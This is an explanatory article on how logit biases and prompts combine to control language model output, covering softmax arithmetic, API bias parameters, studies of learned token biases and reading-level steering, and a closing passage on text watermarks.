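# How logit adjustments and prompts combine in controlling language model output

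## Logits, logit biases and prompts

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers have two main ways to control what it writes without retraining it. They can change the prompt, which is the text the model reads, or they can change the logits, which are the scores the model gives to possible next words, just before the software picks one. A change to the logits is called a logit adjustment.

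Prompts are the familiar control. A company uses one when it tells its chatbot to answer briefly and in French. Logit adjustments get less attention, but their immediate effect follows an exact formula, which is not true of prompts. A recipe site might use both, with a prompt that asks for microwave recipes and a small boost to the word "microwave". The combined effect is hard to predict without looking more closely. The boost may matter only for single words while the prompt shapes the whole text, the two effects may or may not add up, and the prompt may change how much effect the boost has. All of this depends on how the model generates text at a single step.

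### One step of writing

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has an ID number in the model's vocabulary. The same word can have different IDs depending on spaces and capital letters. In OpenAI's example for GPT-3.5 Turbo, "time" has the ID 2435, while " time" with a space in front has the ID 640.

At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Controlling Language Model Generation with NVIDIA's LogitsProcessorZoo* (2024) demonstrates this in code with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model assigns the highest logit to "Paris".

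Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so the software converts them to probabilities with a function called softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i, then its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose for simplicity that a model has only three tokens, " Paris" with a logit of 4, " the" with 2 and " a" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

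The software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy selection) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

Developers can also set a temperature, a number that the software divides all the logits by before softmax. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. The formulas below assume a temperature of 1. At another temperature T, if the software adds a bias b before dividing, the effective bias is b/T, so the same b has a larger effect at lower temperatures.

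### What a bias does to the odds

The simplest logit adjustment is a fixed logit bias, a number that the software adds to a token's logit at every step and under every prompt. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes this parameter as logit_bias. A developer assigns token IDs values from −100 to 100, which the software adds to those tokens' logits before sampling.

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^b. The odds are p/(1−p), the token's probability divided by the total probability of all other tokens. The softmax denominators cancel in this ratio, so the odds of token i are e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all other tokens j. Adding b to z_i multiplies the numerator by e^b and leaves the sum unchanged. The log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), therefore shift by b.

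In the toy example, a bias of 2 on " the" raises its logit to 4, the same as that of " Paris", so each has a probability of about 49%. The odds of " the" rise from 0.13 to 0.95, a factor of about 7.4, or e². " Paris" is still 20 times as likely as " a". A bias takes probability from the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it does not reorder them.

The exponential makes the numbers on OpenAI's scale deceptive. In the recipe example, also from the older version of its help article, OpenAI set a bias on "microwave". A value of 1 often failed to produce the word, 10 produced it too often, and the company settled on 5. The arithmetic makes that unsurprising. Take a step at which the word starts with a probability of 0.1% (an invented figure, but a plausible one for a word that is possible and not expected):

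| Bias | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

Useful logit biases are mostly within a few units of zero. Raising a token's bias from 1 to 10 multiplies its odds by about 8,000.

When a developer biases several tokens at once, the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities changes by a factor of e^(b_i − b_j), where b_i and b_j are their biases, so only the difference between the biases matters. Biases of 5 on both " microwave" and " oven" make both more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary but leave the ratio between them unchanged. With biases of 5 and 3, " microwave" becomes 7.4 times more likely relative to " oven" than it was before. A bias of 5 on every token in the vocabulary would have no effect. A fixed logit bias can therefore only change how likely tokens are relative to one another,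 and a large boost to one token is equivalent to an equally large penalty on all the others.

### Bans

A ban is a logit adjustment of minus infinity. Since e to the minus infinity is zero, the banned token's probability becomes exactly zero and no sampling method can choose it. Every other token's probability is multiplied by 1/(1−p), where p is the banned token's original probability. This factor is close to 1 if the banned token was very unlikely, but it is 10 if the token had a probability of 90%.

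The lowest bias OpenAI's interface accepts is −100, which is not quite a ban. It multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10^(−44), so in practice the token will not appear unless its logit is about a hundred units above all the alternatives. OpenAI's reference page calls the result a ban, while its current help article says that −100 "strongly discourages" the tokens. A bias of 100 makes the selected token practically certain at every step, so it is rarely useful for generating a paragraph of text.

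Bans can target tokens that readers never see. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, gives the example of setting the end-of-text token's bias to −100. The model then cannot finish normally, so it keeps writing until something else stops it, such as a length limit.

### Where the prompt enters

The methods described so far act after the network has computed the logits, whereas the prompt is part of the network's input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, the computation at the current position can draw on every earlier position, including all of the prompt. The prompt stays at the front of the text while the model writes, so it feeds into every layer at every step and may change all of the logits at once.

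The name for this is conditioning: changing a model's predictions by changing the text it reads. Much of it happens in the system prompt, the part of the prompt in which a developer sets the model's role and rules before any user types a word. (OpenAI's newer models use "developer messages" for the same purpose.)

A fixed logit bias does not change the network's computation at a given step. The software adds the bias to the scores the network produces. The bias can affect later steps only by changing which token the software picks, because the model then reads that token as part of the text. If f is the network, the model's ordinary logits are z = f(prompt, text so far). Changing the prompt changes z by amounts nobody can write down in advance. With a bias, z stays the same and the software samples from softmax(z + b), where b is a list the developer wrote.

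OpenAI's introductory example combines the two controls. A system prompt tells GPT-3.5 Turbo to finish the user's sentences, the user writes "Once upon a", and the developer gives both tokens for "time" a bias of −100. OpenAI reports that the model continued with "midnight dreary", from the opening line of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*. The bias removed the expected word, and the replacement came from the probabilities the model gave the other tokens under that prompt. This is one output from one prompt, so it proves little, but it illustrates that when a developer only uses biases to exclude words, the replacement depends on the context.

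### Fixed and context-dependent adjustments

A logit adjustment can be the same at every step, or it can be any function of the text so far, in which case it is a context-dependent logit adjustment.

The microwave boost is fixed. The software adds 5 to the same token at every step, whatever the prompt asks for and whether or not the word has just appeared. With OpenAI's frequency_penalty, a setting from −2 to 2, the developer also sets one number, but the resulting adjustments change as the text grows. A positive value lowers the logits of tokens that have already occurred, and lowers them more the more often they have occurred. In the usual implementation, the software subtracts the penalty once per earlier occurrence. With a penalty of 0.5, a token that has appeared three times loses 1.5 from its logit, which cuts its odds against a token that has not yet appeared to 22% of what they would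 be without the penalty.

Some logit adjustments depend partly on the prompt. Hugging Face's article describes an NVIDIA processor that boosts every token found in the prompt, to keep answers close to the source text. With a boost of 5, the answer to a question about price, based on a product review, repeated "stylish, soft, and colorful". The size of the boost is fixed, but the adjustment is context-dependent because the prompt determines which tokens are boosted.

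Fixed biases and context-dependent adjustments differ in what the software adds to the logits. The effect of a fixed bias still varies, and OpenAI warns developers that it depends on both the model and the prompt, but all of that variation comes from the underlying logits. A context-dependent adjustment can itself change with the prompt, and in principle it can do far more, even imitate the effect of a different prompt. Evidence about one kind of adjustment does not necessarily apply to the other.

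### Who can use these controls

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can adjust its logits freely because the scores are computed on hardware they control. vLLM, a widely used program for serving such models, accepts a fixed logit_bias and clips the values to OpenAI's range of −100 to 100. It also accepts a list of allowed tokens and bans all others by discarding their scores. Its bad_words setting depends on context, banning a word's last token only when that token would complete the word. For more elaborate adjustments, developers can write a logits processor, a small piece of code that runs at every step. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, part of the manual for its Dynamo serving software, describes a processor that receives the token IDs along with the logits, so it can adjust the logits based on the text.

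Support for logit biases is less clear for hosted models. OpenAI's reference page still describes logit_bias and lists GPT-6 Astra among the models the interface serves. But it also warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. The help article restricts logit_bias to "supported Chat Completions models" and does not name them.

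Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, which covers releases up to GPT-5.5, lists logit_bias, temperature and the frequency penalty as unsupported. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide does not mention logit_bias. A model that rejects a temperature setting probably also rejects biases on individual tokens, but a developer would have to test this to be sure.

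Among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit_bias when one user tried it, according to *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI has since deprecated that model and announced a shutdown date in July 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o remain on the reference page's list with no shutdown date, so they are probably the safest choice for anyone who wants a fixed bias on an OpenAI model today.

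Anthropic offers even less control. Developers can send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format, but the service ignores logit_bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The request still goes through, so developers may not notice that the bias has no effect. The Chinese version of the page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, adds that models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a developer sets the temperature below 1.

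Both companies still offer structured outputs, a feature that makes the model's answer fit a format the developer specifies. Providers normally build it by banning, at each step, every token that the format doesn't allow next. Developers using the newest hosted models can therefore still get this one kind of context-dependent logit adjustment, but the provider computes it. Anyone who wants to choose the bias values themselves, or to test how a bias behaves under different prompts, will mostly need an open-weight model.

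## Whether logit biases control words and prompts control whole texts

A natural way to divide the work between the two controls is by scale, with logit biases for individual words and prompts for the text as a whole. The argument for this division has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fixed logit bias adds the same numbers at every step, so it takes no account of context.
2. Properties of a whole text, such as whether an argument holds together, require choices that depend on context.
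3. Therefore a fixed logit bias can only control wording, and anything larger needs a prompt.

The first premise is true by definition, but it only describes the bias. The resulting probabilities still depend on context. Suppose a developer adds 5 to the logit of the end-of-text token. In the middle of a sentence, where that token might have one chance in a million, the bias raises its probability to about 0.015%. After a sentence that could close the text, where it might start at 5%, the same bias raises it to 89%. (These starting probabilities are invented.)

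The second premise holds for some properties, such as the correctness of a proof, which requires each line to follow from the lines before it. It fails for others, such as readability. A text is easy to read if most of its sentences are short and most of its words are common, and a preference for both can stay the same throughout the text.

The conclusion also needs a third, usually unstated premise, that an adjustment which ignores context can't have large-scale effects. But it can. The end-of-text token determines where a text ends, so biasing that one token can change the length of the whole text, even if the bias is the same in every context.

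### The ideal correction

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, worked out when a fixed bias is enough to reach a goal for the whole text. They start with a reward r(x, y), a score for a complete text y written in response to a prompt x. The reward could be 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. They then look for the distribution q over complete texts that maximises

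E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(q ‖ p₀),

where p₀ is the original model's distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number τ sets the price of departing from the original model. The solution is a known result:

q*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

The new probability of each complete text is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the text's reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

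A language model doesn't choose between complete texts, so Cohen and colleagues convert this solution into a rule for single steps. Let s be the text so far and v a possible next token. Define Z(x, s, v) as the average of e^(r/τ) over all the ways in which the original model might finish the text after v. At each step, the ideal distribution over next tokens is then

softmax(z + log Z(x, s, ·)).

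Some logit adjustment can therefore produce the ideal distribution for any such goal, including goals like correctness that concern the whole text, so logit adjustments as a class are not limited to wording. But log Z usually changes with the prompt and the text so far, and a fixed bias can't change with them.

A fixed bias b matches the ideal correction only if log Z splits into two parts:

log Z(x, s, v) = b(v) + c(x, s).

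The first part depends only on the token. The second depends only on the context, so it is the same for every token at a given step and cancels in the softmax. The ideal preference for one token over another therefore has to be equally strong in every context. A preference for full stops over commas might come close to this when the goal is simple prose. A preference for "7" over "8" in calculations doesn't, because it helps with some problems and causes errors in others.

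Real tasks will at best meet this condition approximately. Let ε be the largest mismatch between the ideal correction and the fixed bias in any context, measured as the length of the vector of differences across the vocabulary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected reward J then satisfies

J(with bias) − J(without) ≥ (V/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R · ε · √(T/8).

Here rewards range from 0 to R, T is the number of tokens in the text, and V is the average variance of the reward across the original model's answers to the same prompt. The first term is a lower bound on the gain from the ideal correction, and the second is an upper bound on the loss from using a fixed bias instead. If a model always succeeds on some problems and always fails on the others, V is zero and the bound does not guarantee any improvement, since reweighting the model's answers can't help when all its answers to a problem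 earn the same reward.

The bound is very loose at realistic lengths. For a right-or-wrong reward, R is 1 and V is at most 0.25. With answers of 1,024 tokens, the second term is 11.3ε, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.022. The total mismatch across a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens must then be below about two hundredths of a logit, a condition few real tasks are likely to meet. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular bias will help.

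### A two-token example

A small example shows what a fixed bias misses. Suppose a model writes two-token texts. The first token is A or B, with equal probability. The second is "good" or "bad", and "good" follows A 90% of the time but B only 10%. The developer wants more texts that end in "good" and decides that these should count ten times as much.

One way to do this is to reweight complete texts, as in the formula for q*. Another is to add a fixed bias of ln 10, about 2.3, to the logit of the token "good", which multiplies its odds by ten wherever it can appear.

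| Text | Original model | Complete texts reweighted | Fixed bias on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 45% | 81.8% | 49.5% |
| A bad | 5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| B good | 5% | 9.1% | 26.3% |
| B bad | 45% | 8.2% | 23.7% |
| All good endings | 50% | 90.9% | 75.8% |

With both methods, the second token is "good" 98.9% of the time after A and 52.6% of the time after B. The methods differ only at the first token. Reweighting complete texts raises the probability of A to 82.7% because "good" usually follows A, while the fixed bias leaves it at 50% because "good" isn't an option at that step.

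Z from the derivation is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for A and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for B. The ideal correction at the first step therefore favours A by ln(9.1/1.9), or 1.57 logits.

A larger bias of about 3.7 on "good" raises the share of texts with good endings to 90.9%, but half of them still begin with B. The bias turns bad endings into good ones without making promising beginnings more common. The resulting distribution is also about twice as far from the original model by KL divergence, 0.76 against 0.39.

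In this example, a fixed bias can match the reweighted texts exactly if the developer adds 1.57 to A as well as ln 10 to "good". A and B are alternatives only at the first step, so their relative bias never has to change.

A fixed bias fails when the preference between A and B has to change with the prompt. Suppose that under a second, equally common prompt, B leads to good endings 90% of the time and A only 10%. The ideal correction now favours A by 1.57 under the first prompt and B by 1.57 under the second. With a bias of ln 10 still on "good", the average share of good endings stays at 75.8% whatever the fixed bias on A, because any gain under one prompt causes an equal loss under the other. An adjustment that depended on the prompt would reach 90.9% under both.

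### Adjusting steps and adjusting whole texts

The gap in the example comes from softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to one separately at each step. Under a fixed bias, the probability of a complete text is its original probability, times e to the sum of its tokens' biases, divided by a normalising factor for each step that depends on the text so far. In the example, the factor at the second step is 9.1 after A and 1.9 after B. Dividing by this factor exactly cancels the advantage A gets when the developer reweights complete texts.

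The same thing happens with temperature. Lowering the temperature raises each step's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and normalises them. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that this differs from raising the probabilities of complete texts to the same power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the difference comes from the normalising factors.

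Karan and Du also give an example with two-token texts. The text "ab" has a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. (These add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter here.) With α = 2, a low temperature gives the first token "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, so it favours "b". Squaring the probabilities of complete texts instead gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so it favours "a". The low temperature favours "b" because it adds the probabilities of "ba" and "bb" before squaring, even though each text is less likely than "ab".

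Karan and Du approximated the second method by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change according to the probability of the whole. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this brought models close to the performance of versions trained with reinforcement learning, and on some tasks outside mathematics it surpassed them. It required no further training, but *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates that it takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on MATH500. These experiments changed the sharpness of the distribution and involved no logit bias, but they show how much an adjustment can lose by treating each step separately.

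### What a learned bias achieved

Cohen and colleagues also tested how well a fixed bias works on real tasks. They had a model answer each training problem many times (64 for MATH, a collection of competition problems). For each token, they then estimated how good answers containing it tend to be, averaged over prompts and positions. They weighted each appearance by the inverse of the token's probability at that point, so that common tokens wouldn't dominate. The token's bias is the logarithm of this estimate, after some smoothing.

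For comparison, they trained the same model with LoRA-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts about ten million parameters added inside the network. This compares a fixed bias with fine-tuning and tests no alternative prompts, so it is evidence about the value of context-dependent corrections in general and only indirect evidence about prompts.

On 5,000 MATH problems, the fixed bias raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%, or about 140 more correct answers. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The gain was less clear on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which the original model scored 33.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, while LoRA-GRPO reached 31.1%. But the GPQA test had only 45 questions, so these scores correspond to 10, 13 and 14 correct answers, and the differences are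 too small to distinguish the methods. Cohen and colleagues conclude that LoRA-GRPO remains the stronger method overall.

The theory doesn't strictly cover these accuracy results, because its bound applies only to rewards between 0 and R. The bias came from a reward of zero for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one.

In a second experiment, the goal was to shorten answers to MATH problems without losing accuracy. The table gives the average length in tokens.

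| Model | Original | Fixed bias | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The fixed bias shortened Gemma's answers by 5% and Llama's by 8%, far less than LoRA-GRPO did. It had no visible effect on Qwen. Outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, so most of Qwen's answers must have reached or nearly reached the limit. A bias that moved Qwen's natural stopping point from, say, 3,000 tokens to 2,500 would not show up in this test.

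Cohen and colleagues measured how much the learned accuracy bias changed the probability of each token the model went on to write. On average, it made 137 tokens more likely and 5,602 less likely. Two of the largest increases were for the end-of-text token and " Problem", a string at which the software stops the answer. Tokens that became less likely include " Question" and " Lesson", which often begin a new exercise or a tutorial, and " Alice" and other names from word problems.

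The bias seems to help by keeping the model on the problem and making it finish, without supplying any mathematics. This could plausibly explain the improvement on MATH, since Llama's answers to these problems averaged 941 tokens under the same limit of 1,024, and an answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong. A fixed bias can therefore improve correctness, which is a property of the whole text, but only to the extent that mistakes have a cause that looks the same in every problem.

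The bias for shorter answers has the corresponding weakness. It makes " Check" much less likely because checking takes up tokens, and a fixed bias cannot discourage only the unnecessary checks.

### Reading level and politeness

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that logit biases control words and prompts control whole texts. Its method, SWAI, changes the reading level or politeness of a text by raising the logits of individual tokens.

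SWAI starts with texts that people have labelled, such as news articles rewritten at elementary, intermediate and advanced levels. It compares each token's log-odds in texts of the target level with its log-odds in all the others. It then divides the difference by its standard error, so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores by chance. The result is a fixed table of scores.

At each step, SWAI takes the 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This makes each of those 50 tokens 4.5 times as likely relative to the tokens whose logits are unchanged.

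SWAI's method is close to a fixed logit bias. The scores and the size of the adjustment are constant, but the tokens it applies to depend on the model's 100 candidates at each step. Selecting tokens this way keeps the text plausible but doesn't plan it. SWAI's only information about the target level is a list of token preferences.

An and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each text to one of three classes. The table gives the share of texts it assigned to the intended class.

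| Property | Model | Prompt only | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

Three human annotators also correctly identified the intended reading level of 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate ones and 73% of the advanced ones. These percentages imply a sample of only about 17 texts per level.

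The scores suggest why this works. The highest-scoring tokens for elementary texts include "people", "very", "because" and the full stop, while those for advanced texts include "being", "which", "while" and the comma. Raising the probability of full stops throughout a text makes its sentences shorter, and raising the probability of commas and "which" makes them longer and adds subordinate clauses. A text's reading level is largely the result of many such small choices made consistently.

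Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the push. For reading level with the 8B model, accuracy was 64.7% at a push of 1.0 and 84.5% at 1.5, the best of the four settings. It fell at 2.0 and 2.5, a decline that An and colleagues attribute to tokens that fit the target level but not the sentence.

Two further tests indicate that the effect comes from the content of the table. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy for the individual reading levels fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they used the table for advanced texts to steer towards elementary ones, accuracy for the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. These tests also address the possibility that the judge went by length, since the maximum was 650 tokens for elementary texts, 800 for intermediate and 1,000 for advanced ones. The limits were the same with the shuffled table, and accuracy still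 fell.

The comparison with prompting is much weaker evidence, because both Llama models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. When prompted to paraphrase an article at an elementary, intermediate or advanced level, they did little better than chance. A model trained to follow instructions would probably do far better with the same prompt. The results show that adjusting token logits can change the reading level of a text, but not that it works better than a good prompt.

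It is also unclear how much of SWAI's result comes from the logit adjustment alone. An and colleagues print the prompts for the prompt-only runs, but for SWAI they mention only a "standard paraphrase setup". If the SWAI prompt also named the target level, the 84.5% reflects the prompt and the logit adjustment together. The collapse with the wrong table would then be more striking, because the adjustment would have overridden an explicit instruction.

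In another test, the 8B model continued freely from only one or two opening sentences, and the judge still recognised the intended level in 78% of cases. One of the published examples, an elementary text about the Amazon, uses suitably short sentences and simple words, but it wrongly implies that the Amazon is in Africa when it says "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." A small base model might well have made that mistake anyway, but a table of token preferences cannot prevent it.

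These results suggest that a fixed logit bias can control a property if the same small choices are right almost everywhere in the text, whatever the property's scale. A bias can therefore control reading level, politeness and, to some extent, length, even though these are properties of the whole text. It can't make the digits in sums correct, although each digit is a small part of the text, because they require opposite choices in different places.

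### Adding a little context

Some logit adjustments fall between a fixed bias and a full prompt because they depend on only part of the text. A format mask, for instance, may need to track which brackets are still open. In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) tried to imitate a writing style with an adjustment that depends on at most the last two tokens. He counted which tokens follow which in *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts. He then added the logarithms of the resulting probabilities, multiplied by a strength λ between 0 and 1, to the logits of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, as it continued 20 different openings.

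This helped only for *Don Quixote* with λ = 0.1, where the perplexity of the output under the style statistics fell by 25%. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model, so lower values mean a closer match.) For headlines and abstracts, every strength made the match worse, and high strengths led to incoherent text. Prompting the model to write in the style of Cervantes lowered the *Don Quixote* perplexity by 77%.

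A flaw in Ahmed's formula makes it hard to conclude from the experiment that using two tokens of context works less well than using none, as SWAI does. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the method changes only the logits of tokens that appear in the statistics for the current context. The logit of a token that often follows the last two words in *Don Quixote* therefore falls slightly, that of a token that rarely follows them falls more, and that of a token that never follows them stays the same. As a result, the method can penalise the style it is meant to promote, relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

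The results fit this explanation. As λ rose from 0 to 0.9, the share of output tokens that were among the 5,000 most common in the headlines fell from 83% to 45%. The experiment provides little evidence about how well a correct version would work.

### Where a prompt has its effect

A prompt is available at every step, but it influences some steps more than others, which qualifies the other half of the original claim, that a prompt controls the text as a whole. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses that a model had written under a steering prompt, such as one calling for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). They ran each response through the model again with an ordinary prompt and compared the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute at each token, under the two prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the steering prompt made a large difference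 at some tokens and almost none at others. Other models and other kinds of steering showed a similar pattern.

Heyman and Vandeputte then tried to reproduce the effect of the prompt by adding a vector to the activations, a technique called activation steering. Most earlier methods add the vector with the same strength at every token. Their methods calculate the strength at each token from that token's activations, and they outperformed existing methods on three benchmarks.

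This is evidence about activations, and a large change inside the network doesn't always change the next token. Still, it suggests that a prompt works partly by acting strongly at particular points in the text and leaving the rest unchanged. A fixed logit bias is the same at every step, so its effect varies only with the model's logits.

A few well-chosen tokens can affect everything that follows. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* describes experiments that optimised only the beginning of each solution to a maths problem, for example the first 32 tokens, and left the rest to the original model. The final answers became significantly more accurate, probably in part because the opening commits the model to a strategy.

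## Why the same logit bias does more under one prompt than another

A fixed logit bias shifts a token's log-odds by the same amount in every context. But readers notice how often a word appears, which depends on its probability. The same shift can change that probability a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how likely the token already was under the prompt.

### From log-odds to probability

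A bias of b multiplies a token's odds, p/(1−p), by e^b. Solving for the new probability p′ gives

p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b).

The table shows what a bias of 2 does from four starting points.

| Starting probability | Probability with a bias of 2 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.131 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 4 |

The bias multiplies the odds by 7.4 in every row, but a very unlikely token stays unlikely, and a token already at 95% has little room to rise. A token's responsiveness is how much a given bias can change its probability in a given context.

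For a very small bias, the increase is approximately b·p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. For larger biases, the peak moves. The increase p′ − p is largest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which happens at

p = 1/(1 + e^(b/2)).

A bias of 2 changes a token's probability most when the token starts at 0.27, and raises it to 0.73. A bias of 5 has its largest effect at a starting probability of 0.076, so strong positive biases most affect fairly unlikely tokens. A bias of −2 has its largest effect at a starting probability of 0.73.

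These comparisons use percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the effect is largest for the rarest token. The bias multiplies that token's probability by 7.4, compared with 1.05 for the token that starts at 95%. The ratio can matter in a long text. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 at each of 200 steps, it appears at least once in about 2% of texts, and a bias of 2 raises that to about 14%.

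A larger bias can make up for a low starting probability, but it will be too strong in contexts where the token is already more likely. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes a bias of 9.2. Where the same token starts at 0.02, that bias raises it to 0.995.

### How the prompt sets the starting point

Suppose that a recipe site gives " microwave" a bias of 5. Under a prompt that asks for microwave recipes, the token might have a probability of 5% at some step, and the bias raises it to 89%. Under a prompt that asks for salads, it might have a probability of 0.001% at a similar step, and the bias raises it to 0.15%. (Both starting probabilities are invented.)

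A prompt can raise a token's probability just by containing it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) restates a 2025 finding by Niu and colleagues that tokens in the context are, on average, more likely to come next. A prompt that mentions microwaves for any reason may therefore make the bias on " microwave" more effective.

At the other extreme, some errors in the learned bias for maths problems described in the previous section often had no effect. Cohen and colleagues found that the bias promoted some tokens by mistake because the training data contained too few examples of them, but the model gave these tokens negligible probability in mathematical text. The same errors could become visible under a prompt on another subject.

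### Three factors in activation steering

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied how context limits activation steering and why adding a concept's vector to a model's activations sometimes fails to make the model express the concept. They measured expression as P, the total probability of the tokens associated with the concept.

Let u be the list of changes that steering causes in the logits, and let r be a list with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token. For a small push, the change in P is approximately

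SD(u) · SD(r) · Corr(u, r),

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity. It is large when moving along the vector changes the model's output substantially, whether or not the change favours the concept. The second is responsiveness, which equals √(P(1−P)). The third is alignment, which is high if the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

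The formula also applies to a logit bias. If a developer adds b to the logit of each of the concept's tokens, then u = b·r. The first factor becomes b·√(P(1−P)), the correlation is exactly 1, and the product is b·P(1−P), the small-push formula from above. Responsiveness therefore applies unchanged. Capacity no longer depends on the network, because the bias is added directly to the logits. Alignment is perfect if the developer biases exactly the tokens they want more often, but it can fall if the real goal is a topic. For example, boosting " bank" will do little to produce text about finance under a prompt about rivers.

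Shafran and Geva tested their account on 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-4.1 mini wrote texts that expressed it and neutral texts that did not. The steering vector was the difference between the tested model's average activations on the two sets.

They then increased the steering strength and recorded which tokens gained probability. About 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had been in the top 2.5% before steering, up to the strength at which a language model judge scored the text's fluency at 0.8 out of 1. Large gains outside this group appeared only at strengths that damaged fluency, and hardly appeared at all in two of the models. Similarly, the accuracy of SWAI, the method that adjusts reading level, fell once the push exceeded 1.5.

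The 94.5% figure is not very surprising, because the top 2.5% of a 128,000-token vocabulary is 3,200 tokens, and these usually hold nearly all the probability to begin with. The result for random vectors is more informative. They produced the same pattern as the concept vectors, which suggests that the limit comes mainly from the context and should also apply to other ways of changing the logits.

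In a second experiment, Shafran and Geva measured all three factors in 16,000 passages of web text and compared the top and bottom quarters of each. Low responsiveness made steering 95% less effective, and low capacity made it 84% less. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The formula predicts this for very small pushes, and the experiment shows it also holds for pushes of a practical size.

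### Watermarks as a natural experiment

Text watermarks provide more direct evidence about logits, because many of them add the same number to logits in every context. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that allows software to recognise a model's output. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme on which much later work builds:

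1. Before each step, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software adds a constant, often 2, to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual.
4. A detector later recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green, about half of the tokens in ordinary text should be green by chance.

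The green list changes at every step, so this logit adjustment depends on context. But the size of the bias is constant, and the lists are unrelated to meaning. The number of extra green tokens therefore indicates how much a constant bias can change the output in different kinds of text.

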